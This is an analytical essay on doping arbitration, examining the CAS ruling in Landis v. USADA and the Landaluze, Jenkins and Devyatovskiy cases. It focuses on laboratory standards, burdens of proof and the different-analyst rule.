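Landis appealed to CAS in October 2007, and three new arbitrators heard him in New York over five days in March 2008. David Williams of New Zealand presided, with David Rivkin of the United States and Jan Paulsson of France. On 30 June 2008, the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Arbitration CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008) dismissed the appeal, kept the two-year ban and ordered Landis to pay USADA $100,000 towards its legal fees. The T/E charge, which USADA had lost, was no longer in dispute, so the case depended on the isotope test.

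CAS hears the whole case again rather than reviewing the earlier decision for mistakes. Richard Young, USADA's lawyer, said that Landis had largely copied his appeal from his arguments at the first hearing, and suggested that the new panel use the earlier award as a guide. Williams answered that it was not his panel's job to decide whether the first arbitrators had been right.

The 2003 wording still applied, so any departure from the ISL would shift the burden to USADA. The first panel had found departures in the isotope case, including the late linearity check and the irregular corrections. The CAS panel found none. On most points it added that even if there had been a departure, it would not have caused the adverse finding. The result did not depend on these fallback rulings, but they are often more convincing than the main ones.

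The panel began by holding that it must take the ISL "as it is written and reasonably construed", although several of Landis's experts had interpreted it more strictly. It relied on the sentence, kept in the 2027 edition, that makes compliance with the ISL sufficient whatever other standards require. This is fair to laboratories, which can't be expected to follow rules they weren't given, but it leaves athletes little basis for a challenge where WADA wrote in general terms.

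### The size of the positive

The laboratory measured four breakdown products of testosterone against reference steroids. The figures show how far each fell below its reference, in parts per thousand.

| Breakdown product | A sample | B sample |
|---|---|---|
| Etiocholanolone | 2.58 | 2.02 |
| Androsterone | 3.99 | 3.15 |
| 5-alpha-androstanediol | 6.14 | 6.39 |
| 5-beta-androstanediol | 2.15 | 2.65 |

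Only 5-alpha-androstanediol exceeded the laboratory's threshold of 3.8 (WADA's 3 plus 0.8 for uncertainty) in both samples. (The record of the first hearing gave the B value for androsterone as 3.51, so one of the two figures may have its digits reversed, but both are below the threshold.) An error would have had to change the result by more than 2.3 units in the A sample and about 2.6 in the B sample to bring 5-alpha-androstanediol under 3.8, and few of Landis's complaints concerned errors close to that size.

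### Accreditation and quality controls

Landis argued for the first time on appeal that COFRAC, the French accreditation body, had never accredited the method. If so, the laboratory would lose the presumption altogether. Goldberger, the toxicologist who had testified about the single ion, noted that the accreditation document did not list the procedure for the mass spectrometer step. The document also gave the isotope test's uncertainty as 20%, not 0.8 units. COFRAC corrected this in December 2006, after Landis pointed it out in a pleading.

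The panel found that COFRAC had received the whole method, with a study supporting the 0.8, before its audit on 9 and 10 February 2006, and that the 20% was a clerical mistake. It relied on a statement by Robin Leguy, whom Landis's lawyers had chosen not to cross-examine. Even reducing 6.14 by 20% leaves about 4.9, which is still a positive test result.

The uncertainty study deserved more attention than it got. The laboratory had analysed one pool of urine 30 times over seven months and calculated how much the results varied. That shows how consistent the method is on the same urine. It would not reveal an error that shifted all 30 results in the same direction, or one caused by something in another person's urine.

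Landis's best complaint about quality controls was that the laboratory accepted a control run if three of its four known substances came out within 0.5 units of their true values, but reported an athlete if just one of four steroids was over the limit. The panel found no breach of the ISL, which requires only that controls be "appropriate to the type and frequency of testing". It also noted that all four substances had been within tolerance on the days of both Landis tests, so the lenient rule had made no difference to him.

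The marker compound was outside its tolerance in 4 of 12 measurements. CAS repeated the first panel's answer that the compound was there to time the peaks. It also noted that the compound emerges early, where other material in the urine affects it more than it does the later peaks that decided the case.

### Linearity

The first panel had treated the laboratory's 35-day gap between linearity checks as a departure. About three weeks after that award, the laboratory produced a record of a check done in August 2006. Landis's lawyers called it a forgery because the file was named differently from the others and was in a different folder. Claire Frelat, one of the analysts, testified that it was the original. The appeal panel believed her and concluded that the laboratory had followed its own procedure.

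That doesn't obviously resolve the earlier gap, from 26 June to 31 July, which the panel did not mention in its reasons. An August check could resolve the problem only if "monthly" means once in each calendar month, in which case the June and July checks were already on time. The panel did not explain which reading it used.

The panel's fallback ruling means this dispute did not affect the outcome. Jeanine Jumeau, who had written the instrument's software and parts of its manual, calculated that poor linearity could have changed the result by at most 0.01 units if every check met a tolerance of 0.3, and by at most 0.03 if they met 0.4. The effect is small because linearity matters when an analyst compares a large peak with a small one, and the two deciding peaks were similar in size. Landis's lawyers said that the laboratory's written tolerance was 0.7. Jumeau gave no figure for that tolerance,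 but the error would have had to be nearly 80 times her larger estimate to affect the outcome.

### Finding and measuring the peaks

The CAS panel answered the challenge on peak identification better than the first panel had. Both held that WADA's limit on timing differences applies to comparisons within one instrument, not between two. CAS also found that the laboratory had made such a comparison within the isotope instrument, by matching the times of the peaks in Landis's urine to those in blank urine. The analysts had also matched patterns between the two instruments by eye, but this was only a first step, and no rule prohibited it.

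Landis's experts objected that the height of a peak represents different things on the two instruments, so a tall peak on one could be a short peak on the other. The panel replied that USADA's argument contradicted this, since the relevant steroids contain about the same amount of carbon, but it did not explain why it preferred USADA's argument. Its second reply, that differences in height do not change the order in which the compounds emerge, was sounder. The panel gave no fallback ruling on causation here, and it is hard to see what one could have been, because the size of the measured difference would prove nothing if the analyst had measured the wrong compound.

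The next dispute was over manual integration. The carbon value of a peak depends on where the peak starts and stops and on how much background signal is subtracted. Software can make these choices, but the Paris analysts adjusted them by hand. Simon Davis, the engineer who had watched them work in 2007, thought manual adjustment was suitable for diagnosing bad data but not for repairing it. Landis's lawyers added that some of the analysts had as little as four months' experience, and that they had also adjusted the controls by hand, so the controls could not reveal an error the analysts made consistently.

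The panel found that the practice complied with the laboratory's procedures and sided with the USADA experts who called it scientifically sound. Davis's demonstration at the hearing damaged his case, because to change the carbon value even slightly he had to put the start and stop points in places that looked arbitrary to the panel. That is good evidence that ordinary differences in judgement could not have produced a difference of 6.

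The analysts had also admitted that some of the traces were poor. Under the ISL, a method "should avoid interference", which the panel read as requiring laboratories to develop a suitable method, not to produce a clean trace every time. The panel accepted that any contaminants near the deciding peaks were too small to matter. Brenna, the Cornell chemist, saw a flat signal on both sides of the 5-alpha-androstanediol peak, which meant nothing was overlapping it. Landis's expert Goodman conceded that he did not really know whether small contaminants were interfering.

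### Custody and the mislabelled column

WADA's technical document on custody required a continuous record of who held a sample. The Paris records showed when technicians had done something with a bottle, but not always when they had taken it or returned it. In two records, different people removed the A bottle from the refrigerator at overlapping times. Myriam Garcia, who had filled in one of those records, said she had confused two colleagues named Martin.

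The panel held that laboratories must follow the "concepts" in the technical document, not its literal terms, and that testimony could fill the gaps. It used the same reasoning to excuse the corrections without initials or dates. Allowing the laboratory to do less than the text said is hard to reconcile with holding Landis to the standard as written when he asked for more. The first panel had read the technical documents more strictly, both on these corrections and on the three ions.

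The panel's fallback ruling was again stronger. Nobody disputed that the urine was Landis's or that the bottles had stayed in the laboratory's controlled area. The panel reasoned that a gap in the A bottle's record could have caused the positive only if a technician had tampered with the urine, and called that "fanciful". It did not discuss accidental contamination, but an accident with the A bottle would not explain the positive B sample.

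The last main challenge concerned the chromatography column, the long tube that separates the compounds. Both sides agreed that the two instruments needed the same type of column, because a different type can change when compounds emerge and even their order. The documentation package listed two different types.

USADA said that a service engineer, Le Petit, had put in his own column to test the mass spectrometer, then put the laboratory's column back, and that nobody had changed the name in the record. Le Petit might not remember doing it but said that he "must absolutely have changed it". The entries in the maintenance log were out of order and all in one handwriting, which Landis's lawyers took as a sign of fraud. The panel attributed the order of the entries to an administrative error.

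A witness's account of his usual practice is modest evidence about one visit two years earlier. The chemistry is much stronger evidence, because with the wrong column the known standards would have emerged at times too far off for the analysts to miss. However, when the panel rejected the complaint about the log, it added that nobody had proved that the log's disorder affected the finding, even though the 2003 rule did not require an athlete to prove that.

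### Runs that the analysts overwrote

The first panel had left open whether the ISL's audit-trail requirement covered deleted control runs. CAS decided the point in the laboratory's favour. The rule required a trail for "all changes to reported data", which CAS read as covering changes made to results after the laboratory had produced them, not the steps taken to produce them. CAS said that a final file showing the settings was enough to guarantee that nobody had manipulated the data during manual integration.

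But Mongongu and Frelat had both repeated runs and saved the new ones under the old file numbers, which erased the earlier runs. Frelat gave innocent reasons, such as forgetting to close a valve. Nobody can check such reasons from the final file, because it contains only the run that the analyst kept. Suppose, with invented figures, that a badly adjusted instrument fails its control half the time. An analyst who may run the control up to three times and keep a pass will get one in 87.5% of cases, and the file will show only the pass. USADA replied that the raw data survived, but the files could not contain the overwritten runs.

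Landis's lawyers alleged that the analysts in his case had hidden bad runs in this way. They cited time gaps in the A and B sequences as signs that somebody had rerun controls and overwritten the results, and said Frelat had confirmed this at the first hearing. USADA replied that Frelat had explained the repeats and that nobody had selected favourable results. The panel found no credible evidence of a cover-up, and the controls that the analysts kept agreed with those from more than 75 other samples.

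The ruling also matters for later cases because it let a laboratory benefit from the presumption without keeping any record of its failed controls, the records an athlete would most want to see.

### What the reprocessing could test

The panel had a second reason to reject several of these challenges, because the deciding difference had stayed above 3 under every procedure in the supervised reprocessing of May 2007. The difference was largest with the newer software, which Davis had expected to detect peaks better. Landis's lawyers objected that the analysts had failed to reproduce their original results in more than twenty attempts. The panel accepted this, but found that the deciding difference had changed by less than the 0.8 allowed for uncertainty.

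The panel used the automatic results inconsistently. When Landis pointed out that automatic subtraction had also put the blank urine above 3, the panel replied that the procedures Davis had asked for might be unsound. Elsewhere it treated the results of those procedures as confirmation, reasoning that the sample was positive however the analysts processed the data. If automatic subtraction is unreliable, its positive result for Landis is weak evidence too. The finding would then rest on the manual result and the large margin, which are probably enough to support it.

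The exercise also tested only the last step of the analysis. Every procedure started from the same recorded signal, so all of them would have repeated any mistake in preparing the urine or choosing the peak. The B sample is better evidence against an accident in preparation, because a second analyst prepared it from a separate bottle. But that test wasn't blind. Frelat said she had aimed to confirm the first result, and the panel saw no breach in that.

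### Counting the audit twice

The laboratory was presumed to have followed the rules because it was accredited. The panel also relied on the accreditation audit to reject Landis's attempts to rebut that presumption. The auditor had found nothing wrong with the types of quality control. He had watched Frelat match peaks and raised no concern. He had also watched her integrate by hand, and the panel thought he "would surely have noted a deficiency" had there been one.

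According to USADA, the auditor had gone through the ISL point by point, and when a specialist sees a practice and accepts it, that is some evidence that the practice complies. This evidence is also more specific than the presumption, which covers everything a laboratory does.

But the panel inferred a lot from his silence. USADA did not call him, so nobody could ask how closely he had watched or what he thought the ISL required. Landis's lawyers said that Frelat was still in training at the time and had worked only on blank urine. The panel answered that her training made her competent. COFRAC's document had contained a serious error about uncertainty for seven months. WADAwatch (2009), a blog hostile to the anti-doping authorities, described the audit report as mostly minimal, formal confirmation. It also made the fairer point that an audit shows a laboratory can work properly if it works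 the way the auditor saw.

The difficulty is greatest when an athlete argues that an accredited method itself breaches the ISL. Every accredited method has passed an audit, so if the auditor's acceptance is enough to settle the question, the athlete can hardly ever succeed. The panel avoided this problem on peak identification by also reading the technical document itself, but on manual integration it cited only the auditor and USADA's experts, and no provision of the ISL.

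### Whose experts the panel believed

The panel preferred the evidence of Ayotte, the head of the Montreal laboratory, to that of all Landis's experts on every matter she covered. Landis's lawyers objected that WADA's code of ethics barred directors like her from testifying for athletes. She replied that she had never testified directly in support of an athlete, but had sometimes advised athletics' international federation against pursuing a laboratory's finding. She said she would not have agreed to testify unless she had strongly believed in this finding. The panel found her answer truthful. It also reasoned that Brenna, who had held a WADA grant, and Ayotte both had an interest in keeping their reputations for unbiased judgement. Both sides had accepted Botrè, the first panel's scientist, and neither had questioned him at the first hearing.

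These answers deal with honesty, and there is no good reason to doubt hers. But they do not solve the problem of selection, since directors who think a finding is wrong still do not testify. The panel made that problem worse by giving Goldberger's evidence on custody less weight, partly because his laboratory was not WADA-certified and did not follow the ISL. Laboratories that follow the ISL are in WADA's system, and on Landis's reading of the ethics code, their directors may not testify for an athlete, so an athlete could not call the kind of expert the panel found most persuasive.

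The panel did have reasons specific to this case. Goodman had pasted whole passages of Landis's appeal brief into his expert statement, errors included. Goldberger admitted that a lawyer had drafted a sentence in his statement that called upholding the ban "morally and ethically wrong". The same sentence appeared in the other experts' statements. Some of the evidence against Landis also came from people whose authority did not depend on running a WADA laboratory. Jumeau had written the instrument's software, and Dwight Matthews belonged to the group that had invented the technique.

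The panel also addressed Amory's argument that the four breakdown products should rise and fall together, which the first majority had left unanswered. It found the science inconclusive because testosterone gel has highly variable effects and Amory had drawn his conclusions from studies of oral and other forms. This reasonably answers a claim that the result was impossible, but it is weaker as evidence of doping, which USADA still had to prove.

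### Fraud allegations and costs

Landis's closing brief accused the laboratory of fraud in at least four documents. The panel found no evidence of fraud, and thought that some of Landis's experts had failed to distinguish poor practice from dishonesty. Davis had written that the laboratory covered up its errors to establish a violation. Under questioning, he said he did not think the staff had set out to mislead people, but then said he stood by what he had written.

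One of the four documents was the log of reference solutions that had made Campbell suspect fraud. Agnes Gaillard, who kept the log, explained that she had recopied it, which accounts for the uniform handwriting. The recopying may also account for the altered years, since someone copying old entries in 2007 could easily write 2007 by mistake. Landis's lawyers had twice asked for Gaillard to be available but decided both times not to question her. The panel thought it unfair to accuse a witness of forgery without putting the accusation to her.

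CAS appeals of this kind normally cost the athlete little beyond a filing fee. The panel ordered Landis to contribute $100,000 because he had dropped none of the arguments he had lost, had pursued fraud claims without evidence, and had required witnesses to travel to New York and then not called them. USADA put the expense for nine such witnesses at about $60,000. Sanctioning that conduct is defensible, but a less wealthy athlete may still read the order as a warning, because the panel also cited the failure of all his defences. Athletes who challenge a laboratory often have to raise many possible faults before their experts know which ones matter.

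WADAwatch complained that USADA had raised the issue of costs only after the hearing, and that the arbitrators were too close to Young. It also reported that Young had chaired the redrafting of the Code in 2006 and 2007. If so, the lawyer who prosecuted Landis was leading the revision that made it harder for later athletes to shift the burden of proof. That gives some support to the suspicion that the case influenced the new wording, but WADAwatch is a partisan source, and Young's role does not show what the drafters intended.

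### The argument continues in the journals

Statisticians and chemists kept disputing the evidence after the award. In *The science of doping*, a commentary in *Nature*, Berry (2008) called the quantitative evidence against Landis "non-informative". In 2009, *Clinica Chimica Acta* published an exchange about the laboratory's data.

In *Bad Science*, Blackledge (2009), a former government forensic chemist, reviewed both tests and found both unreliable. He criticised the isotope test's peak identification, standards and manual integration, largely repeating objections that CAS had rejected. In the T/E test, he argued, the laboratory had extracted the urine badly and monitored only one ion, and its epitestosterone peak overlapped with another and barely rose above the noise. These T/E criticisms go further than the ruling on the ions. An epitestosterone peak that is hard to measure makes the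 ratio uncertain even if the testosterone figure is right.

Bowers (2009), in *Advocacy versus impartial scientific review*, replied with what he called an impartial review of the isotope data. He had attended the reprocessing as USADA's representative, so he was hardly a neutral reviewer. In a passage that WADAwatch quotes, he concluded that there was "no possibility" that an analytical error had produced the finding. The large margin justifies confidence, but not enough to rule out error. He also cited Douwe de Boer's report. De Boer had watched the B analysis for Landis and called the laboratory's work transparent and professional, but he added that he could not see the data behind the 0.8 uncertainty or the history of the blank urine, both of which Landis later obtained.

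WADAwatch also reports Blackledge's claim that the Paris laboratory detected synthetic testosterone at more than three times the rate of other accredited laboratories, and at over six times the rate of the one in Los Angeles. A laboratory that needs only one positive steroid will report more athletes than one that needs two. The Paris laboratory might also have tested more athletes who doped, and the rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

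In *Floyd Landis*, a letter to the same journal, Faber (2010) set aside the quality of the data and asked how often a clean athlete would test positive on the isotope test even if the laboratory had measured everything correctly. He argued that nobody had published a proper answer. He compared Landis to a suspect whom the police find by searching a DNA database, with no other evidence pointing to him.

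Invented numbers can illustrate his concern. Suppose that 20 athletes in 1,000 have used testosterone and the test catches 18 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 980, there will be about 10 false positives, and about 64% of the athletes who test positive will be users. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, that share rises to about 95%. The same laboratory work can therefore justify very different degrees of confidence, depending on the false positive rate, which even a perfect documentation package does not contain.

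Faber's own figures on the T/E ratio come from a survey of 25 accredited laboratories covering 2005. The laboratories reported 955 positive findings with ratios between 4 and 6, and further investigation had confirmed only 3. For ratios between 10 and 15, the range that includes Landis's disputed ratio of about 11, isotope tests confirmed 11 findings and failed to confirm 14. Some laboratories had no isotope instrument and did not always learn the outcome of follow-up tests, so Faber went too far in taking an unconfirmed result in the lowest range as near-proof that the athlete was clean. But the survey does show that a moderately raised ratio was weak evidence by itself.

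Faber's argument has less force against Landis's isotope result, which was about twice the limit. A clean athlete who might reach 3.1 by chance would be much less likely to reach 6.1 and then 6.4. But that is an informal judgement, and Faber was asking for a number. The presumption does not help supply that number, because it concerns whether a laboratory followed its rules, not how often a laboratory that follows them will be wrong.

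### Landis's admission in 2010

Landis was still asserting his innocence when Berry wrote. In May 2010 he admitted to doping (The Science of Sport, *Floyd Landis admits to doping and other allegations*, 2010), so his earlier denials are worth very little as evidence.

Landis's admission would confirm the laboratory's stage 17 finding only if he admitted using testosterone shortly before or during the 2006 Tour. An admission to using other drugs, or testosterone in other years, would make the finding more plausible, because a cyclist who doped at other times is more likely to have doped during that Tour, but the result could still have been a false positive.

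Neither kind of admission could show that the laboratory complied with the ISL or recover the control runs that the analysts overwrote. The arbitrators had to decide whether it had complied from the records and witnesses before them in 2007 and 2008, and their reasoning about the audit and the experts would have the same weaknesses even if Landis had confessed to everything.

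## Landaluze, Jenkins and two Belarusian hammer throwers: athletes who rebutted the presumption

Landis lost despite a well-funded legal team and thousands of pages of laboratory evidence. Between 2006 and 2010, four other athletes won against accredited laboratories, including the Paris laboratory that had tested Landis. Iñigo Landaluze, a Spanish cyclist, and LaTasha Jenkins, an American sprinter, won because of one sentence in the ISL, which required different analysts to work on the A and B samples. Vadim Devyatovskiy and Ivan Tsikhan, hammer throwers from Belarus, relied on the same sentence, but their case also exposed an altered instrument record.

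Arbitrators decided all three cases under the 2003 wording or under federation rules modelled on it, so any departure from the ISL shifted the burden of proof to the organisation.

### The different-analyst rule

Version 4.0 of the ISL, dated August 2004, required the laboratory that analysed the A sample to confirm the B sample too. It also stated, "A different analyst must perform the 'B' analytical procedure." The person who had analysed the A sample could still set up the instrument, check its performance and verify the results. The ISL did not define "analytical procedure", and most of the later argument was about what the term covered.

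Much of a steroid analysis is done by hand. Analysts measure out a portion of urine, extract the steroids with solvents, prepare the extract for the instrument and put it in a vial. The instrument then runs by itself. Busy laboratories split the manual work between several people, so an analyst may do some of the steps on the A sample and different steps on the B sample months later.

David Black, the chairman of the Aegis Sciences Corporation and Jenkins's expert, thought the rule was meant to stop an analyst from repeating a mistake from the A sample on the B sample, and to make deliberate tampering harder. USADA disputed the second purpose. It argued that drafters worried about fraud would not have kept both samples in one laboratory or let the first analyst near the instrument during the second test. That is a fair point about fraud, but it doesn't address the purpose of catching honest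 mistakes.

### Landaluze: the laboratory's director confirmed the breach

Landaluze tested positive for testosterone after winning the 2005 Dauphiné Libéré, a French stage race. The laboratory reported a T/E ratio above WADA's limit in both samples. According to Doping.nl's case summary, *TAS 2006/A/1119 Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI) c. L*, the Spanish federation ruled on 5 May 2006 that the analysis had not met all the requirements and could not fully guarantee the result. The UCI appealed to CAS and asked for a two-year ban.

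CAS rejected most of Landaluze's complaints about the laboratory. The one that succeeded came from a report by Douwe de Boer, who later watched the B analysis for Landis. De Boer noticed that the analyst who tested the B sample had also worked on the A sample. She had dissolved the A extract, transferred it to a vial, evaporated it, dissolved it again and injected it into the instrument.

The American Arbitration Association's *United States Anti-Doping Agency v. LaTasha Jenkins*, which quotes the Landaluze ruling at length, shows that the facts in Landaluze were barely disputed. The panel's president asked Martial Saugy, another expert at the hearing, whether the rule prohibited the same analyst from handling both samples. Saugy agreed that it prohibited any such handling. When the president asked Jacques de Ceaurriz, the Paris laboratory's director, whether this had happened, he said that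 it had, that the laboratory's own custody record made it clear, and that it was a departure from the ISL. He put the overlap between the two analysts at 10% and blamed the workload.

The UCI now had to prove that the overlap had not caused the positive result, and it offered no evidence. It argued in its brief that a departure could not have led to the finding unless somebody established that the analyst had made a mistake. This reversed the burden of proof, because the UCI had to show that no such mistake had affected the result. At the hearing, its representative said only that any departures were insignificant and had certainly not caused the result.

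The panel accepted that an analysis can last for days, that analysts move between tasks, and that a small laboratory would find it much harder to keep two analysts' work separate than a laboratory with a staff of 50 to 100. It also reported some laboratory directors' view that coded samples already protect athletes, because the analyst doesn't know whose sample it is. The panel called this reasoning rational and plausible but said that arbitrators do not write the rules. WADA had heard the directors' objections and kept the requirement.

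The panel found that nobody had shown whether the breach caused the positive test. The UCI had the burden of proof on that question, so it lost. Cyclingnews' *CAS acquits Landaluze on technicality* reported CAS's statement that the decision was not a declaration of innocence. According to Cycling Weekly's *Landaluze cleared by CAS of doping charges*, the panel wrote in its award that Landaluze had benefited from a formal rule protecting the rights of the accused.

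A doping panel of FINA, the international swimming federation, soon extended the ruling. In a case against an athlete named Oliva, one analyst had opened both bottles and extracted epitestosterone from both samples. The panel called the departure serious enough for an acquittal and cited Landaluze. In the passage quoted in the Jenkins award, the panel does not consider whether the federation could prove the breach harmless, although Landaluze was decided on a federation's failure to prove that.

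### Jenkins: two laboratories, the same breach

Jenkins won a 100-metre race in Heusden, Belgium, on 22 July 2006 and gave a urine sample that evening. The accredited laboratory in Ghent found norandrosterone, a breakdown product of the steroid nandrolone, at 7.8 nanograms per millilitre in the A sample and 12.3 in the B sample. The limit was 2, or 2.32 after allowing for measurement uncertainty. The accredited laboratory in Cologne then ran isotope tests on both samples. According to USADA, both showed a difference of about 10 parts per thousand, and a difference of 3 was enough to show a synthetic source.

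Her case cost far less to prepare than Landis's. Michael Straubel, who ran the sports law clinic at Valparaiso University in Indiana, represented her with four law students. They obtained an order for some of the laboratories' operating procedures, but the documentation packages showed the breach, because analysts had initialled the steps they performed. USADA gave the panel this summary of how the analysts divided the work:

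| Laboratory and step | A sample | B sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ghent: measuring out and extraction | Analyst 1 | Analyst 4 |
| Ghent: chemical treatment of the extract | Analyst 2 | Analyst 1 |
| Cologne: measuring out and extraction | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 |
| Cologne: purification of the extract | Analyst 2 | Analyst 1 |

The numbering restarts for each laboratory. In both laboratories, someone who had worked on the A sample also worked on the B sample, but nobody did the same step on both.

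USADA argued that this satisfied the rule. The directors of the two laboratories, Franz Delbeke of Ghent and Wilhelm Schänzer of Cologne, agreed. Delbeke added that he did not think the rule was needed to protect the integrity of the work. USADA also distinguished the Landaluze case, in which one analyst had done all of the B analysis and part of the A analysis.

USADA's own expert, Larry Bowers, undermined its argument. He had helped to draft the rule, and he testified that the Ghent laboratory had broken it and that Cologne appeared to have done so too. He said the drafters had chosen the word "must" deliberately, although he would probably word the rule more clearly now. After the hearing, USADA conceded that "analytical procedure" covered all the steps in the table and that analysts had worked on both samples.

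The three arbitrators, chaired by the Canadian lawyer Yves Fortier, found unanimously against both laboratories. They noted that the rule referred to a single "procedure", which suggested that anyone involved in one step on the A sample had to stay away from every step on the B sample. The rule also listed the tasks that an A analyst could repeat, and none of the steps in the table was on the list. Following Landaluze, they held that an analyst who had taken part in the A procedure could not touch, handle or manipulate the B sample during its analysis.

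This strictness did not always help Jenkins. She also argued that the two scientists who certified each result should have stated expressly that they had reviewed it independently and found it reliable. The ISL required two independent reviews and a record of the process, but not that statement. The panel found that signed certifications were enough, and adopted the Landis majority's view that better practice elsewhere does not create a rule.

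### Why the second laboratory did not save the result

USADA had much more evidence on causation than the UCI had. Two laboratories had tested the urine by two methods, and every result was positive. Bowers explained that if a Ghent analyst had added nandrolone to an extract, this would not have produced the positive isotope results in Cologne. He could not see how the departure could have caused the finding.

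The panel rejected this because Cologne had broken the same rule as Ghent. It wrote that "two wrongs do not make a right" and held that USADA could not use either laboratory's result, or both together, to prove the breach harmless.

This is weak reasoning about evidence, because neither laboratory has to be faultless for their agreement to count. Two witnesses with poor eyesight who separately read the same number plate are better evidence than one. If sharing analysts gave each laboratory a 5% chance of reporting a false positive (an invented figure), and the mistakes were independent, both laboratories would be wrong in only 0.25% of cases.

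There was evidence that a mistake in one laboratory would not have affected the other. According to Bowers, Cologne and Ghent analysed urine from different bottles, and Cologne tested the A sample before Ghent tested the B sample. The table also shows that the Ghent analyst whose involvement broke the rule worked on an extract of the B sample, so an accident at that step would not have affected Cologne's result.

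The B result at Ghent was 58% higher than the A result, and Jenkins's side suggested that bacteria might have degraded the urine. Delbeke testified that he had found no sign of this, and Bowers said that bacterial degradation does not affect an isotope test. Even Black wrote that the data documented the presence of norandrosterone, while maintaining that the breach should invalidate the results.

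The panel might have justified its conclusion more convincingly by relying on the wording of the athletics federation's rule, which differed slightly from the Code's. The rule required USADA to show that the departure "did not undermine the validity" of the finding. This is arguably harder to prove than that the departure did not cause the finding, because a result can lose some of its reliability even if it is correct. The panel used the two wordings interchangeably and did not develop the point.

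Jenkins had argued for strict enforcement on different grounds. She said laboratories would have little reason to obey the ISL if breaches had no consequences, and that only the staff accused of breaking the rule could reveal an analyst's mistake or tampering. She also argued that athletes, who are strictly liable for what is in their urine samples, should be able to insist that laboratories comply strictly too. The panel adopted much of this language. This is a reasonable argument for a rule that excludes results automatically after a breach, but WADA's rule gave the anti-doping organisation a chance to defend the result.

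In its award of 25 January 2008, the panel set the results aside and ordered USADA to pay the arbitration costs, though each side paid its own legal fees. The panel said it had not found that the breach caused the positive test, or determined whether Jenkins had used a prohibited substance.

### Why the breach was easy to prove and hard to answer

To prove this kind of breach, an athlete needs a list of names or initials and the text of the rule. Laboratories have to record who handled a sample, so the evidence is in their own documents. A reader can see the same initials in both packages without understanding chromatography. Landis's challenge to the identification of peaks, by contrast, required specialists to argue about how two instruments measured time.

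Proving the breach harmless is much harder because a second analyst is supposed to expose mistakes that nobody has noticed. If the first analyst mislabels a vial and then makes a similar mistake on the B sample, the two results may agree and the record may look normal. The laboratory can call the analyst to testify that there was no mistake, but the analyst can't report a mistake they didn't notice. The Landaluze panel called it virtually impossible to prove such a negative.

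In Landis's case, the arbitrators were able to have the raw data processed again under different settings to see whether his result fell below the limit. Most of the alleged faults were in the measurement, and an expert could calculate the size of some of them. An expert cannot similarly calculate the effect of one analyst's involvement in two tests. Landis could not make the argument that had worked for Landaluze, because the Paris laboratory had used a second analyst to prepare Landis's B sample for the isotope test.

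"Virtually impossible" is still too strong. Laboratories process blank urine alongside an athlete's sample, and if an analyst had been contaminating extracts, the blanks should sometimes have come out positive. Schänzer testified that Cologne had run a blank, a quality control and another suspicious urine with Jenkins's sample. The panel did not discuss these controls when it considered causation. The controls would make a general fault in the analyst's work less likely, though they would not rule out a swap of two vials.

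USADA might also have had the urine tested again. Ghent recorded 50 millilitres in the B bottle and used three 5-millilitre portions for its analysis, so some may have been left over. If any remained in good condition, analysts who had never handled Jenkins's samples could have repeated the test. This would not have been the official B analysis, but the athletics rules allowed USADA to establish facts by any reliable means. The award mentions no such attempt.

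### The hammer throwers: unexplained differences between samples

Devyatovskiy finished second and Tsikhan third in the hammer throw at the Beijing Olympics on 17 August 2008. The accredited Beijing laboratory reported synthetic testosterone in both men's urine. Devyatovskiy's T/E ratio was 8.1 in the A sample and 8.0 in the B sample, and Tsikhan's was 7.8 and 6.7. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) took away their medals that December. It also barred Devyatovskiy, who had served a two-year ban for an earlier offence, from all future Olympics.

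The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Vadim Devyatovskiy v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2010) covers both men's appeals. Fortier, who had presided over the Jenkins panel, was one of the three arbitrators. The panel first had to decide which burden of proof applied, because the IOC had put the words "could reasonably have caused" into its rules for Beijing before the new Code took effect in January 2009. The panel refused to apply those words because the 2003 Code was still in force and did not let organisations change the burden of proof. It resolved the contradiction against the IOC, which had created it.

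The panel correctly called the new wording a substantial change, but it overstated the burden by saying the athlete must prove that the departure *had* reasonably caused the finding. Bowers made much the same mistake in his article.

The athletes' experts complained that the isotope results, which are differences from the reference steroid in parts per thousand, varied too much between the A and B samples.

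| Steroid | Tsikhan A | Tsikhan B | Devyatovskiy A | Devyatovskiy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Androsterone | 2.93 | 1.76 | 0.19 | 2.02 |
| Etiocholanolone | 2.61 | 1.80 | 0.62 | 2.24 |
| 5-beta-androstanediol | 3.34 | 4.19 | 3.71 | 3.38 |
| Testosterone | 6.16 | 6.80 | 4.63 | 5.07 |

Both men's testosterone values stayed above 3, but some of their other values moved by more than the laboratory's uncertainty of 1. The laboratory had used two instruments and thought this explained part of the variation. Paul Scott, the athletes' main expert, accepted that changing instruments could shift every value by a similar amount, but these had moved in different directions and by different amounts. He objected to keeping the convenient values and ignoring the rest. Schänzer, now testifying for the IOC, suggested that steroids behave differently in an instrument's furnace, but he did not have the supporting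 data with him.

The panel found a departure because several values fell outside the laboratory's acceptable range, "whatever that range may be", though neither the ISL nor the technical documents specified one. It did so partly because the laboratory had refused to disclose a section of its operating procedures that might have helped. The panel's approach was much more generous to the athlete than the Landis appeal, where a complaint usually failed if Landis could not point to a written requirement.

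The burden moved to the IOC, and the panel considered the two men separately. Tsikhan's testosterone result was well over the limit and fairly stable, so the panel accepted that the variation did not invalidate it. But Schänzer himself called Devyatovskiy's result borderline and said he would have examined the athlete's earlier steroid results before reporting it.

Saugy, another IOC expert, tried to introduce such earlier results on the second day of the hearing. They might have supported the IOC's case, but the panel excluded them because they came far too late. The IOC later claimed that the laboratory's former director, Moutian Wu, had confirmed that somebody checked both men's histories before the positives were reported, but Wu had testified that he received no information about the athletes.

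### The analyst and the altered sequence list

The athletes also invoked the different-analyst rule. They said that one person had done the whole T/E analysis of each B sample after being heavily involved with the A sample, and that two others had worked on both isotope tests. The IOC admitted the overlap but argued that these analysts had done only technical work on the A samples and never had access to open portions of both. It also argued that the panel should not follow Landaluze and Jenkins, because those panels had applied version 4.0 of the ISL, while version 5.0 governed the Beijing tests.

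The experts discussed this in private and agreed that, in the T/E test, the analyst had handled open B samples but only closed vials from the A samples. They left the legal interpretation to the panel. The different-analyst rule was a contested issue in the case, but the award's headnotes, which summarise its main holdings, do not mention the rule, so they give no basis for treating the award as a third ruling like Landaluze and Jenkins.

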